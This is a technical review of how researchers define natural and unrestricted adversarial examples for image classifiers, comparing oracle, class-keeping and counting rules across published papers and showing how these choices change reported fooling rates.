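# Defining a Natural Adversarial Example: Oracles, Validity Conditions and Measured Fooling Rates

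## Classifiers, oracles and fooling rates

A natural adversarial example is a realistic image that a classifier mislabels but people recognize correctly. Researchers search large photo collections for such images or make them with an image generator, and use them to learn where a classifier fails outside its standard test set. The main result is usually a percentage called the fooling rate, which many papers call the "attack success rate". It depends on the classifier and on several definitions that differ between papers.

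### The classifier and the true label

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, represented as a long list of pixel values, and returns f(x), one class from a fixed list. The list for ImageNet, the photo dataset used in much of this research, has 1,000 classes, including broccoli, forklift and many dog breeds. It has no class for "none of these". Similarly, a digit classifier given a photograph of a sofa still returns a digit. The model under attack is called the victim classifier.

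To call f(x) a mistake, we need a correct answer to compare it with, but the label supplied with a test image may itself be wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled the ImageNet validation images with trained annotators and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show no object from any ImageNet class. One image labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, so a correct answer of "suspension bridge" counts as an error. The new labels change average scores only modestly, with ordinary supervised classifiers gaining at most 1.2% accuracy, but a 12% chance of a wrong label is a problem when a single image is presented as a classifier's mistake.

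Researchers therefore speak of an oracle, o, which is whatever they take to give the true class o(x) of an image x. The oracle is usually a group of people. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) calls human labellers perhaps the best available approximation to the truth in object recognition, but says they do not define it, because people also make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. An oracle also cannot classify every image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give their oracle an extra "garbage class", which ordinary classifiers lack, for images that nobody can label.

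### Small perturbations and the free label

The earliest work on adversarial examples in deep networks made very slight changes to ordinary photographs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that the network classifies correctly, while it misclassifies a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for such copies in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong class and searched for the smallest change r to an image x that made the network f assign x + r to that class. In one set of pictures, the network classified every altered image as an ostrich.

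A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described a faster method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the classifier's error, then changed every pixel in that direction by the same small amount, ε. An ε of .007, about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, was enough to change an ImageNet classifier's answer.

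Szegedy and colleagues assumed that a small perturbation cannot change what object an image shows. If x′ is a slightly altered copy of an image x of class y, this assumption gives o(x′) = o(x) = y, so a computer can check whether f(x′) ≠ y without anyone looking at x′. Goodfellow and colleagues call this a heuristic labeller, which copies labels from nearby points and takes the place of a human one. It is used because paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. Goodfellow adds that the size limit is there to keep the label known, though many people think it is meant to hide the change from view. He would happily test classifiers on all possible images if someone could label them.

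Even here, the assumption that an altered image keeps its original label can fail. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also altered 100 digits from MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, while keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value on a scale from 0 to 1. With a distance of 0.3, people changed their answer on 21% of the digits altered by an automated method. With 0.4, they did so on 37% of the digits altered automatically and 88% of those altered by hand. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise with the same total size of change left the bird clearly visible. A limit of .007 per pixel is too small for such a replacement, so copying the original label is safe there, but it becomes less safe as the limit grows.

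### Images made from scratch

A class-conditional generator takes a random vector z and an intended class y, and returns an image g(z, y) without starting from an original photograph. Changing z gives a different image, ideally of the same class.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two neural networks train against each other. The generator turns z into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator improves by learning to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Designers control the class by also giving the generator y, and in one common variant they train the generator to produce images that an auxiliary classifier recognises as y.

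With a text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, the user specifies the class in a text prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers called the text embedding. A second network starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of, say, 50 steps, guided by the embedding. The network works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

An attacker with either kind of generator looks for an image where f(g(z, y)) ≠ y. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) searches over z in a GAN. *SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps z fixed and adjusts the numbers that encode the class word in a Stable Diffusion prompt.

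Either way, there is no nearby labelled photograph from which to copy the label. The attacker knows only which class the generator was asked to draw, so y is the requested class, which may not match what the image shows. Song and colleagues therefore had crowd workers label the images. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) train the generator itself to fool f. They warn that it could ignore the requested class and draw the class that the attacker wants f to output. The classifier would then be right every time, but the attack would appear to succeed. They also had human judges assess images.

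Image generators can produce the wrong object even without an attack. In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) prompted Stable Diffusion with "papillon", a breed of toy spaniel, and got butterflies. *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune* (2023) reports that the class name "crane", meant as the bird, yields construction machines. In *Diversity and Diffusion*, Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) got the performer Drake instead of a duck, and also measured the overall effect. Their classifier scored 80.8% on real ImageNet photographs and 68.5% on images that Stable Diffusion made from the class descriptions. After they clarified 105 ambiguous prompts, the score on generated images rose to 72.2%.

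Comparing f(x) with y on the first batch of generated images would give a "fooling rate" of 31.5% before any attack. This rate, called the clean error, includes both the generator's mistakes and the classifier's. If the generator draws a butterfly when given another label, a classifier that answers "butterfly" is correct but counted as wrong. A classifier that misses a generated whiskey jug may have a real weakness, since ImageNet's whiskey jugs are all clay jars with distinctive labels and the generator draws other kinds.

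*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025 and found that the later ones follow prompts more closely and make images that are easier for classifiers trained on real photographs to recognize. This reduces the problem of generated images that don't match their intended label y, but an attack brings part of it back. The attack selects images for which f(x) differs from y, which can happen because the image shows the wrong thing or because it shows the right thing in a way that is hard to classify.

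Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 broccoli images have undergone class drift, meaning that people no longer see broccoli in them. The classifier names those 20 correctly and misclassifies 5% of the other 980, which is 49. Comparing f(x) with y then gives 69 apparent mistakes, but 20 of them (29%) are the generator's errors. In general, if a share d of the images has drifted and the classifier's error rate on the rest is e, the fraction of apparent mistakes due to drift is d / (d + (1 − d)e). For a given d, this fraction is larger when the classifier is more accurate. If the attack is strong enough to make the classifier miss half of the proper broccoli images, the fraction falls to about 4%.

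### Kinds of attack, and the fraction itself

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a door with face recognition, who has to be mistaken for someone with access, not just for a random stranger. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so on the same images the targeted rate can never be higher, and it is often far lower. When any error counted, Dunn and colleagues fooled an ImageNet classifier with more than 99% of their generated images within 40 training steps. With a chosen target class, it typically took around 100 steps to get past 10%.

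Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the classifier and can calculate which change to an image most increases its error. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the images against one model and tries them on another, and the fooling rate usually drops. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single faint pattern that can be added to any photograph. The pattern made for GoogLeNet fooled that network on 78.9% of images and another network, VGG-16, on 39.2%.

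The fooling rate is a fraction:

fooling rate = number of successes / number of attempts

The numerator and denominator of a fooling rate both need a definition. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count a success whenever adding the pattern changes the label that the classifier f assigns, regardless of the true label. Their numerator therefore includes an image of broccoli that f labels as cauliflower without the pattern and as broccoli with it.

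Lin and colleagues report a success rate of 43.5%, or 87 of 200 attempts. Each attempt is a run of 20 small adjustments that yields 20 images, and it counts as a success if at least one of them is a good adversarial image. The 200 runs therefore produced 4,000 images, of which at least 87, or 2.2%, were successful, though the true number may well be higher. Either runs or images can serve as the denominator, but 43.5% is the share of runs that succeeded, not the share of images that fool the classifier.

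### One request for broccoli

Broccoli is one of the ten classes that Lin and colleagues used. Suppose the prompt is "An image of a broccoli", so y is broccoli. An attack adjusts the encoding of that word, the generator produces an image x, and the classifier labels x "cauliflower". A computer can detect this mismatch by itself, but whether the classifier is wrong depends on what a person sees in the image.

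| A person sees | Is the classifier wrong? | Did the generator draw what the prompt asked for? |
|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | Yes | Yes |
| Cauliflower | No | No |
| A strawberry | Yes | No |
| Nothing recognisable | No true class to compare with | No |

Everyone would count the broccoli, provided it looks natural enough. The cauliflower is a correct answer, and it is counted in the numerator only if nobody checks the image. Researchers disagree about the strawberry, because the classifier has certainly made an error, but on a picture that nobody asked for. The unrecognisable image is little evidence about the classifier, which had to pick one of its 1,000 classes for any input. Song and colleagues gave their crowd workers an "N/A" button for such cases.

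Lin and colleagues found an unnatural-looking broccoli in 8 of 100 images (8%) before any attack and in 24 of 400 (6%) during it, so the attack did not increase the rate for this one class. But the 400 images include every step of every run, so we can't tell from this count how many of the images that fooled the classifier looked unnatural.

Any fooling rate depends on four choices, all of which arise in the broccoli example. One is which images count as natural and so belong to the set S. Lin and colleagues want images that look realistic to people, whereas Dunn and colleagues accept an unrealistic image as long as its class is recognisable.

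The oracle can be the researchers themselves, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, or a majority of five crowd workers, as in Song and colleagues'. The contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) made the oracle's job as easy as possible by admitting only unambiguous pictures of a bird or a bicycle. Whether the strawberry counts as an adversarial example depends on whether the image must keep its intended class.

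A fooling rate also depends on which attempts are counted. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an attack that starts from an existing image can be scored as a success without causing an error. If the classifier already gets the image wrong, the attacker can leave it unchanged. If the image has two valid labels, the attacker can push the classifier from one to the other. A third of ImageNet's validation images show more than one class, so the second method is available for many images.

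## The published definitions compared

Nearly every definition of an adversarial example compares the classifier's answer with some other answer. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions of their day by which answer that is. An attacker starts with an image x and alters it slightly to get x′. For x′ to count as an adversarial example, the classifier's new answer, f(x′), must differ from one of these:

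- its old answer, f(x), which they call "prediction change"
- the true class of the original image, o(x), which they call "corrupted instance"
- the true class of the altered image, o(x′), which they call "error region"

The three definitions agree when the classifier got the original right, so that f(x) = o(x), and the alteration left the class alone, so that o(x′) = o(x). All three comparisons are then with the same label. Faint noise on a correctly classified photograph usually meets both conditions. Generated and heavily edited images may not, and then the definitions come apart. Suppose x is a photograph of broccoli:

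| f(x) | What x′ shows | f(x′) | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | Broccoli | Cauliflower | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broccoli | Cauliflower | Cauliflower | Yes | Yes | No |
| Broccoli | Cauliflower | Broccoli | No | No | Yes |
| Cauliflower | Broccoli | Cauliflower | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cauliflower | Broccoli | Broccoli | Yes | No | No |

Only the last column has a "yes" exactly where the classifier mislabels the image it is given, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend that definition for general use. They worked with strings of 0s and 1s, where the true label is 1 only if certain chosen bits are all 1. If a classifier has learned this rule perfectly and an attacker flips one of the chosen bits in a string labelled 1, the true label and the classifier's answer both change to 0. The classifier is still right, but the first two definitions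 count the altered string as an adversarial example.

The definitions also differ on unaltered images. If x′ = x, prediction change is impossible, so an unaltered image is never an adversarial example under the first definition. The other two conditions both reduce to f(x) ≠ o(x), so the second and third definitions count any unaltered image with an ordinary error as an adversarial example.

### Definitions that require a changed answer

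Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, use prediction change and nothing else. They train a GAN, plus a second network called an inverter, which turns an image x into a vector from which the generator can roughly reproduce x. Then they look for the nearest vector whose image gets a different label:

x′ = g(z*), where z* is the z closest to the inverted x such that f(g(z)) ≠ f(x)

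This formula uses no oracle or true label by design, since the method is for comparing classifiers on unlabeled data. "Natural" here means that the generator produced the image, so a fooling digit has a thicker or thinner stroke instead of the specks of noise that older attacks would have added.

The definition used by Zhao and colleagues admits two kinds of example that are not errors. One is a correction of an answer that was already wrong. In one of their experiments, a classifier told churches from towers with a test accuracy of 71.3%. With only two classes, changing a wrong answer gives the right one if the image still shows the same kind of building. Zhao and colleagues describe their search as guaranteed to find a changed answer. If they ran it on a random sample of test images, about 29% of the searches would start from an error, and many of the "adversarial examples" from those searches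 would be corrections.

The other kind comes from changes to the building itself. The search got churches classified as towers by sharpening the roof, narrowing the building or changing a tree into a tower. A person might well agree with the classifier's new answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge an "implicit assumption" that small changes keep the class, and they saw it fail in some cases where the changes were large. Their pilot study asked people whether the generated digits looked handwritten and which of two was closer to the original, but did not ask people which digit they saw.

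A search that always succeeds gives every classifier a fooling rate of 100%, so Zhao and colleagues instead report the distance between the two vectors. On handwritten digits, this distance averaged 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% test accuracy and 1.61 for a neural network with 98.71%. The distance is a sensible way to rank classifiers, but it can't be converted into a fooling rate.

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, had already argued that the definitions of the time overlooked the oracle. They defined it as a task-specific, noise-free process that generates the true labels, and left noisy oracles for future work. Their definition has three conditions:

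- f(x) ≠ f(x′)
- x and x′ are close, by a distance that reflects how the oracle sees them
- o(x) = o(x′)

The distance in the second condition leaves out whatever the oracle ignores. Someone reading a handwritten digit pays no attention to the background pixels, so changes there shouldn't count for much. The oracle doesn't have to be human. For malicious PDF files, it can be a virtual machine that opens each file and records what the file does.

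The third condition rules out altered images that actually show another class. Wang and colleagues note that it becomes redundant if the oracle almost never gives different answers for two images it finds very similar. They say most earlier papers assumed this without saying so.

However, the three conditions do not require the classifier to get x right. If it gets x wrong and x′ right, as in the last row of the table above, x′ still counts as an adversarial example. This looks like an oversight, because Wang and colleagues describe the usual procedure as altering a correctly classified image. Adding the condition f(x) = o(x) would fix this, since f(x′) would then have to differ from o(x′).

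Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, were interested in exactly that last row, but they gave the name to the original image. For them, a natural adversarial image is a photograph x with correct label y such that

f(x) ≠ y, and f(x + η) = y for some imperceptible change η

Their example is a photograph of a man that the network classifies as a woman. When they add a change too faint to see, the network classifies it correctly. The original photograph is the adversarial example under their definition, but under Wang and colleagues' conditions it would be the altered copy.

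Rozsa and colleagues decide whether a change is imperceptible by aligning the two images and computing a similarity score, with a cutoff of 0.95. The printed formula has the score below the cutoff, which would select pairs that look different. This is presumably a mistake, since the rest of the paper requires similar pairs.

Rozsa and colleagues tested 40 networks, each trained to judge one attribute of a face, such as gender or youth. Nearly 73% of the misclassified training images were natural adversarial images under this definition. No faint change that they tried would correct the other 27% or so. The definition therefore covers errors near the border between two answers and excludes those where the network is furthest off. Anyone looking for a classifier's worst failures would probably be more interested in the excluded errors.

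The 73% is hard to generalize to other settings for two reasons. First, each network had only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always corrected it. With 1,000 classes, a faint change could also turn one wrong answer into another. Second, the correct labels came from the dataset, whose attributes include "attractive" and "big nose", and whether a network is wrong about those depends a good deal on who labeled the photographs.

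### Whether ordinary errors count

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, excluded ordinary errors on purpose. *MagNet* describes a defense that screens and cleans up images before the classifier sees them. It defines an adversarial example by two conditions:

f(x) ≠ o(x), and x is not in S

Here S is the set of images that occur naturally for the task, meaning those that the task's data-generating process produces with non-negligible probability. On this definition, "natural adversarial example" is a contradiction in terms. Meng and Chen give two reasons for the second condition. First, errors on natural images are already called test errors and reflect poor generalization. Second, finding such errors would require people to collect and label enormous numbers of images. The second reason is now somewhat weaker, because researchers have since filtered large photo collections to build ImageNet-A,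 a set of real photographs that classifiers mislabel.

Membership of S depends on where an image comes from, not on how it looks. If someone prints an adversarial image and photographs the printout, Meng and Chen still place the photograph outside S. Membership also depends on the task. A photograph of a tiger is natural, but it is outside S for a digit classifier because a process that supplies handwritten digits would hardly ever produce such a photograph.

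Meng and Chen's oracle can label an image as unlikely to belong to the task. A digit classifier always returns a digit, so its output differs from the oracle's on every photograph of a tiger, and each of these photographs counts as an adversarial example. An attacker could therefore reach a fooling rate of 100% against any digit classifier, however good, by submitting photographs of tigers. The definition suits a defense that is supposed to reject strange inputs, but it is no use for measuring how well a classifier recognizes digits.

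Song and colleagues put ordinary errors back in. They give two definitions, one for the traditional kind of adversarial example and one for their own kind. In the notation used so far, the traditional set is

A_p = {x′ in S : there is an x in T with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x) = o(x) = o(x′) ≠ f(x′)}

and the set of "unrestricted" adversarial examples is

A_u = {x in S : o(x) ≠ f(x)}

T is a set of test images, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change. S is the set of images that the oracle can label, which Song and colleagues take to be all images that look realistic to people. An unrecognizable image is outside S, so it belongs to neither set of adversarial examples. The chain in the first formula combines three conditions: the classifier labels x correctly, x and x′ show the same class, and the classifier labels x′ incorrectly.

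The claim that A_p is contained in A_u is correct, because any x′ in A_p is in S and has o(x′) ≠ f(x′), and these are the only conditions for membership in A_u.

Song and colleagues also describe the second set as the first without the limit on the size of the change. This is accurate, even though the definition of A_u also leaves out the starting image, the correct first answer and the class that has to stay the same. Those conditions only matter while ε ties x′ to a particular starting image. If ε grows without limit, x can be any test image, so a misclassified x′ qualifies as long as the classifier gets at least one test image of the same class right, which any usable classifier does for every class.

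The definition of A_u doesn't require an attacker either. A photograph from an ordinary test set belongs to A_u if the classifier mislabels it.

Song and colleagues use a generator to find members of A_u. They describe an ideal generator that can produce every image in S and nothing else, and whose images always show the requested class, so that o(g(z, y)) = y. Every image with f(g(z, y)) ≠ y would then be an unrestricted adversarial example, and nobody would have to look at the images to confirm it. Counting successes by f(x) ≠ y alone can be called the assumed-label rule. The rule is exact for an ideal generator, but Song and colleagues did not rely on it for their real one.

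### Intending to fool and succeeding

Goodfellow instead prefers to define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker "has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", though he notes that there is no standard definition. The input doesn't have to resemble an existing image. One of his examples is his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a good vision model tagged only as "material". It counts because he deliberately looked for a setting that would confuse the model. By the same logic, an identical photograph taken by chance would not be an adversarial example.

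Under this definition, an image can be adversarial even if it doesn't fool the classifier. Goodfellow allows this because people want to talk about a classifier's error rate on adversarial examples. If an image had to fool the classifier to count as adversarial, that rate would always be 1.

The point applies directly to A_u, every member of which the classifier gets wrong by definition. A set like this can't serve as the denominator of a fooling rate. The denominator has to be some larger set C of candidates, such as all the images that an attack produced:

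fooling rate = number of images in both C and A_u / number of images in C

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 realistic images and 400 of them fool the classifier. By Goodfellow's definition, all 1,000 are adversarial examples and the classifier's error rate on them is 40%. By Song and colleagues' definition, only the 400 are adversarial examples, and the fooling rate is 40%. The percentage is the same, but the choice of definition matters when someone publishes a set of "adversarial examples" for others to test on. If the set contains only the 400, the original classifier will have 0% accuracy on it, and another classifier's error rate on it can't be compared with the original 40%.

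### What "natural" refers to

For natural adversarial examples, Lin and colleagues use the same formula as Song and colleagues' second set:

A = {x in S : o(x) ≠ f(x)}

The difference is in S, which Lin and colleagues describe as all images that "naturally arise in the real world and look realistic to humans". This sets two conditions, one on an image's origin and one on its appearance. An image from Stable Diffusion can meet the second but not the first, so S, taken literally, contains none of the images they generate. They seem to treat appearance as the condition that matters, and say that they use Stable Diffusion to approximate natural-looking images.

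If the test of origin did count, S would be close to Meng and Chen's, and each of a classifier's errors would meet exactly one of the two definitions. Errors on images inside S would be natural adversarial examples, and errors on images outside it would be adversarial examples in Meng and Chen's sense.

The formula doesn't include the class that the generator was asked to draw, so any realistic image counts if f(x) differs from o(x). This can be called the loose rule. When Lin and colleagues count their own successes, they switch to a strict rule, o(x) = y ≠ f(x), which also requires the image to show the requested class y. They also start only from images that the classifier gets right, which the formula doesn't require.

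Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, use the same formula for both unrestricted and natural adversarial examples. They also describe natural examples as a narrower subset, which the formula doesn't separate from the rest. In practice, the distinction depends on how the image was made. An image generated from random noise is "natural", while one generated from a reference image is only "unrestricted".

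This distinction depends on how an image was made, so two images with identical pixels could get different names. How an image was made is also less clear-cut than it sounds. To alter a reference photograph, VENOM first runs the diffusion process in reverse to find a noise pattern that would reproduce the photograph, and then generates from that pattern. An image made without a reference also starts from noise, but that noise is random rather than computed from a photograph.

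The rule also doesn't clearly cover the original kind of natural adversarial example. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues trace the term to real images that are hard to classify because of lighting, viewpoint or surroundings. Such a photograph is neither generated from noise nor made by altering a reference image.

Other researchers use the word in nearly the opposite way. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, say that methods starting from noise produce a new image of the same concept, when what they want is to edit a given photograph. They call their edited photographs natural adversarial examples, and VENOM's rule would deny them the name. Their attack sends written requests to an image editor, asking for a new background, different weather, or another color or material. A success needs two things:

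f(x′) ≠ y, and a multimodal language model accepts the edit

The language model compares the two images side by side. It checks that the edit is a plausible result of the request, that the main subject is still the same, and that nothing else has changed. It therefore does part of what the oracle does, although it doesn't have to classify either image.

Song, Go and Jung also count an attempt as a failure if the request names another ImageNet class and the classifier predicts that class. If a request puts the broccoli next to a candle, for example, a prediction of "candle" is not a success. This rule is sensible because the editor may well have drawn the candle. Between 0.9% and 6.5% of their requests named another class. The earlier formulas have no such rule because they all assume that each image has a single true class.

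### Testing the inclusions

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, tried to put the various kinds in order. They define three sets:

- unconstrained: A_U = {x : f(x) ≠ o(x)}
- constrained: A_C = {x + δ : x in S, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(x + δ) ≠ o(x + δ)}
- natural: A_N = {x in S : f(x) ≠ o(x)}

S is the set of natural images, and δ is the change made to one of them. They conclude that A_N is contained in A_C, which is contained in A_U.

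The second inclusion is immediate, because the classifier gets every image in A_C wrong. The first depends on allowing δ to be zero. A change of size zero is within the limit, so any misclassified photograph x belongs to A_C, even if it is unaltered. If δ had to be nonzero, x would belong to A_C only if another natural image lay within ε of it. A typical photograph in a dataset has no such neighbor in that dataset, so the inclusion would usually fail.

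Under Collins and colleagues' definition, a misclassified photograph is always a constrained adversarial example, partly because the classifier doesn't have to get the starting image right. Song and colleagues' traditional set, A_p, does require this. With no change, x and x′ would be the same image, and the classifier would have to be both right and wrong about it. An ordinary error therefore gets into A_p only if the test set happens to contain a correctly classified image of the same class within ε, which is almost never the case. Both sets are nevertheless supposed to describe the same traditional attacks.

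Rozsa and colleagues' definition of natural adversarial images describes roughly the overlap between A_N and A_p if the starting image in A_p can be any image, not just one from the test set, and if "imperceptible" means the same as "within ε". The corrected copy could then be the starting image x, and the misclassified photograph would be its adversarial neighbor x′.

Collins and colleagues credit A_U to Song and colleagues, but the two groups define it differently. Collins and colleagues' oracle has to assign a class to every allowable image, including pure noise, whereas Song and colleagues admit only images that look realistic. Song and colleagues' "unrestricted" set therefore has the same form as the set that Collins and colleagues call "natural", and Lin and colleagues call it natural too. Readers can't tell from the name alone what someone means by an unrestricted adversarial example.

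The term "constrained" is also ambiguous. The AdvDiff attack uses the victim classifier to steer a diffusion model as it removes noise. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues list AdvDiff among the methods that make natural adversarial examples, since it can start from random noise. Collins and colleagues compared its images with those the same model makes without steering, and found so little difference that they classify the results as constrained, even though no photograph is involved. Both groups apply their own definitions correctly, but Collins and colleagues accept a generated image as the reference, while Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues accept only a picture that the attacker supplies.

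Collins and colleagues also measure something different from what they define. All three of their sets use an oracle, but the success rate they report is the percentage of misclassified samples, and they do not mention a person checking what each sample shows.

### The most demanding definition

Fazlija and colleagues wrote their definition because they found earlier discussions imprecise. It covers only images that someone made by altering an original x. The original must have exactly one correct label, c, and the classifier must get it right, so f(x) = c. They also specify that the attack must not work by limiting the size of the change to the pixels. The altered image x′ then has to meet three conditions:

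1. The label that people most often give to x′ is the same as the one they most often give to x.
2. The classifier's answer, f(x′), differs from that label.
3. People's average rating of how modified x′ looks is within Δ of their average rating for x.

The first two conditions use the label with the most votes as the oracle, so a class chosen by three of five people counts as much as one chosen by all five. They set Δ to 0.2 in their own study.

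The third condition replaces an informal requirement that the image should look natural. Fazlija and colleagues define it relative to the source of the original images, not photorealism. ImageNet photographs are often old, small and badly lit, so an altered image with the same faults is acceptable. An attack on cartoons can also meet the condition, even though the results don't look like photographs. The averages appear to be taken over images as well as raters. If so, the condition applies to an attack's output as a whole, and an attack could meet it with one crude image among many subtle ones.

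The formula has a small gap because it doesn't require people to label the original image correctly. ImageNet includes the dhole, a wild dog that many people would not recognize. Suppose most people call the original a fox, the classifier correctly answers "dhole", and neither answer changes after an invisible edit. All three conditions hold, since people give both images the same label, the classifier disagrees with it, and the edit can't be seen. Yet the classifier is right both times. Fazlija and colleagues clearly intend the people's label to be c, and stating that would close the gap.

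They leave out images made from scratch, such as Song and colleagues', "for simplicity", explaining that the first and third conditions need a reference image. The first certainly does, but one could replace that condition with o(x′) = y, where y is the class the generator was asked to draw, which would give the strict rule. The third compares two averages, so real photographs of the same kind could in principle replace the missing originals.

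### The conditions side by side

In the table, a "reference image" is a particular starting image x. "Class kept" means the image must still show the reference's class or, for a generated image, the class the generator was asked to draw. The entries describe the published definitions, which are sometimes looser than the rules the same researchers used for counting.

| Definition | Reference image needed? | Oracle needed? | Class kept? | Must look unmodified? | Must f get the reference right first? |
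|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozsa and colleagues | No, but a corrected copy must exist | No, uses the dataset's label | Assumed for the copy | Yes, the copy must look like the photograph | No, f must get the photograph wrong |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the oracle | No |
| Meng and Chen | No | Yes | No | No, and it must not be natural | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | No | Assumed | No | No |
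| Song and colleagues, A_p | Yes | Yes | Yes | Change limited to ε | Yes |
| Song and colleagues, A_u | No | Yes | No | No, but it must look realistic | No |
| Goodfellow | No | Only to score the result | No | No | No |
| Lin and colleagues | No | Yes | No, but yes when counting | No, but it must look realistic | No, but yes when counting |
| Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, "natural" | No, and none allowed | Yes | No | No, but it must look realistic | No |
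| Collins and colleagues, A_N | No | Yes | No | It must be a natural image | No |
| Collins and colleagues, A_C | Yes | Yes | No | Change limited to ε | No |
| Song, Go and Jung | Yes | A language model compares the images | Yes | No, but the edit must be plausible | No |
| Fazlija and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on average | Yes |

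## Whether the image must keep its intended class

An attacker who requests a picture of broccoli may get a picture of something else. Researchers count such pictures in three different ways, and the choice can greatly change the fooling rate. In one experiment with generated house numbers, the rate for the same attack was 100% under one rule and 4% under another.

### The three rules

The intended class y is the one that the attacker requested or, for an edited photograph, the class of the original. An image x counts as a success under these conditions:

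- strict rule: o(x) = y and f(x) ≠ y
- loose rule: o(x) ≠ f(x), whatever y was
- assumed-label rule: f(x) ≠ y, whatever the image shows

The strict and loose rules both need an o(x), so an image that nobody can recognize never counts under either. The assumed-label rule needs no people because it assumes the image shows y.

Every strict success is also a success under the other two rules. If people see the broccoli that the attacker requested, then o(x) and y are the same class, so if f(x) differs from one, it also differs from the other. On any batch, the strict rate therefore can't exceed the loose rate or the assumed-label rate, though either of those two can be higher than the other.

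Suppose an attack on broccoli produces 100 images:

| Images | People see | Classifier answers | Strict | Loose | Assumed-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Broccoli | Broccoli | No | No | No |
| 30 | Broccoli | Cauliflower | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | A strawberry | Cauliflower | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Cauliflower | Broccoli | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | Cauliflower | Cauliflower | No | No | Yes |
| 6 | Nothing recognizable | Cauliflower | No | No | Yes |
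| **Successes** | | | **30** | **39** | **47** |

The fooling rate for the same classifier and images is 30%, 39% or 47%, depending on how errors are counted. The assumed-label count treats as errors five cauliflowers that were classified correctly and six images that have no correct label. It also misses three real errors, cauliflowers that the classifier labelled as broccoli, because broccoli was the requested class.

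The loose rate minus the assumed-label rate is 3 − 5 − 6 = −8 points, and only the last three kinds of image in the table affect this difference. The order would reverse if those 14 images were instead 12 cauliflowers called broccoli, one cauliflower called cauliflower, and one unrecognizable image. The loose rate would then be 30 + 6 + 12 = 48%, and the assumed-label rate would be 30 + 6 + 1 + 1 = 38%. The strict rate would still be 30%, since none of the changed images shows broccoli.

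An attack is unlikely to produce a batch like that directly. Attacks search for images with f(x) ≠ y, and many keep only those. The 12 cauliflowers called broccoli, for which f(x) = y, then drop out, and the rates must follow the order strict ≤ loose ≤ assumed-label. The loose rate could still be the highest if someone tested the images on a different classifier, such as one that labels any vegetable on a chopping board "broccoli".

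If every image shows what the attacker requested, all three rates are equal. Otherwise, each of the other two rates can exceed the strict rate by at most the share of images that don't show y. In the batch above, that share is 20% and the gaps are 9 and 17 points. If the share were 1%, the gaps would be at most 1 point, and a paper's choice of rule would rarely matter.

The strict and assumed-label rates are also linked by an equation:

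strict rate = assumed-label rate × share of the images with f(x) ≠ y in which people see y

In the example, this is 47% × 30/47 = 30%. The second factor, 30/47 or 64%, measures how often people agree with the request when the classifier doesn't, and readers can easily mistake it for a fooling rate.

### Song and colleagues' labeled digits

The best-known rates for generated adversarial images are of this kind. Song and colleagues attacked two handwritten-digit classifiers that had mathematical guarantees against small pixel changes. For each classifier and each digit from 0 to 9, they generated 1,000 images with a GAN. Their search restarts from a new random vector whenever it fails, so they kept only images that the classifier did not label as the requested digit, and the assumed-label rate was 100% before anyone looked at the images.

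They then showed each image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers picked a digit or pressed the "N/A" button, and the majority decided. To check the procedure, they also had workers label real MNIST digits, and the majority votes matched the dataset's labels 99.6% of the time.

The published success rates are 86.6% for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. The second figure is the share of samples in which people saw the requested digit. All of the samples fool the second classifier by construction, although Song and colleagues write that 88.8% do.

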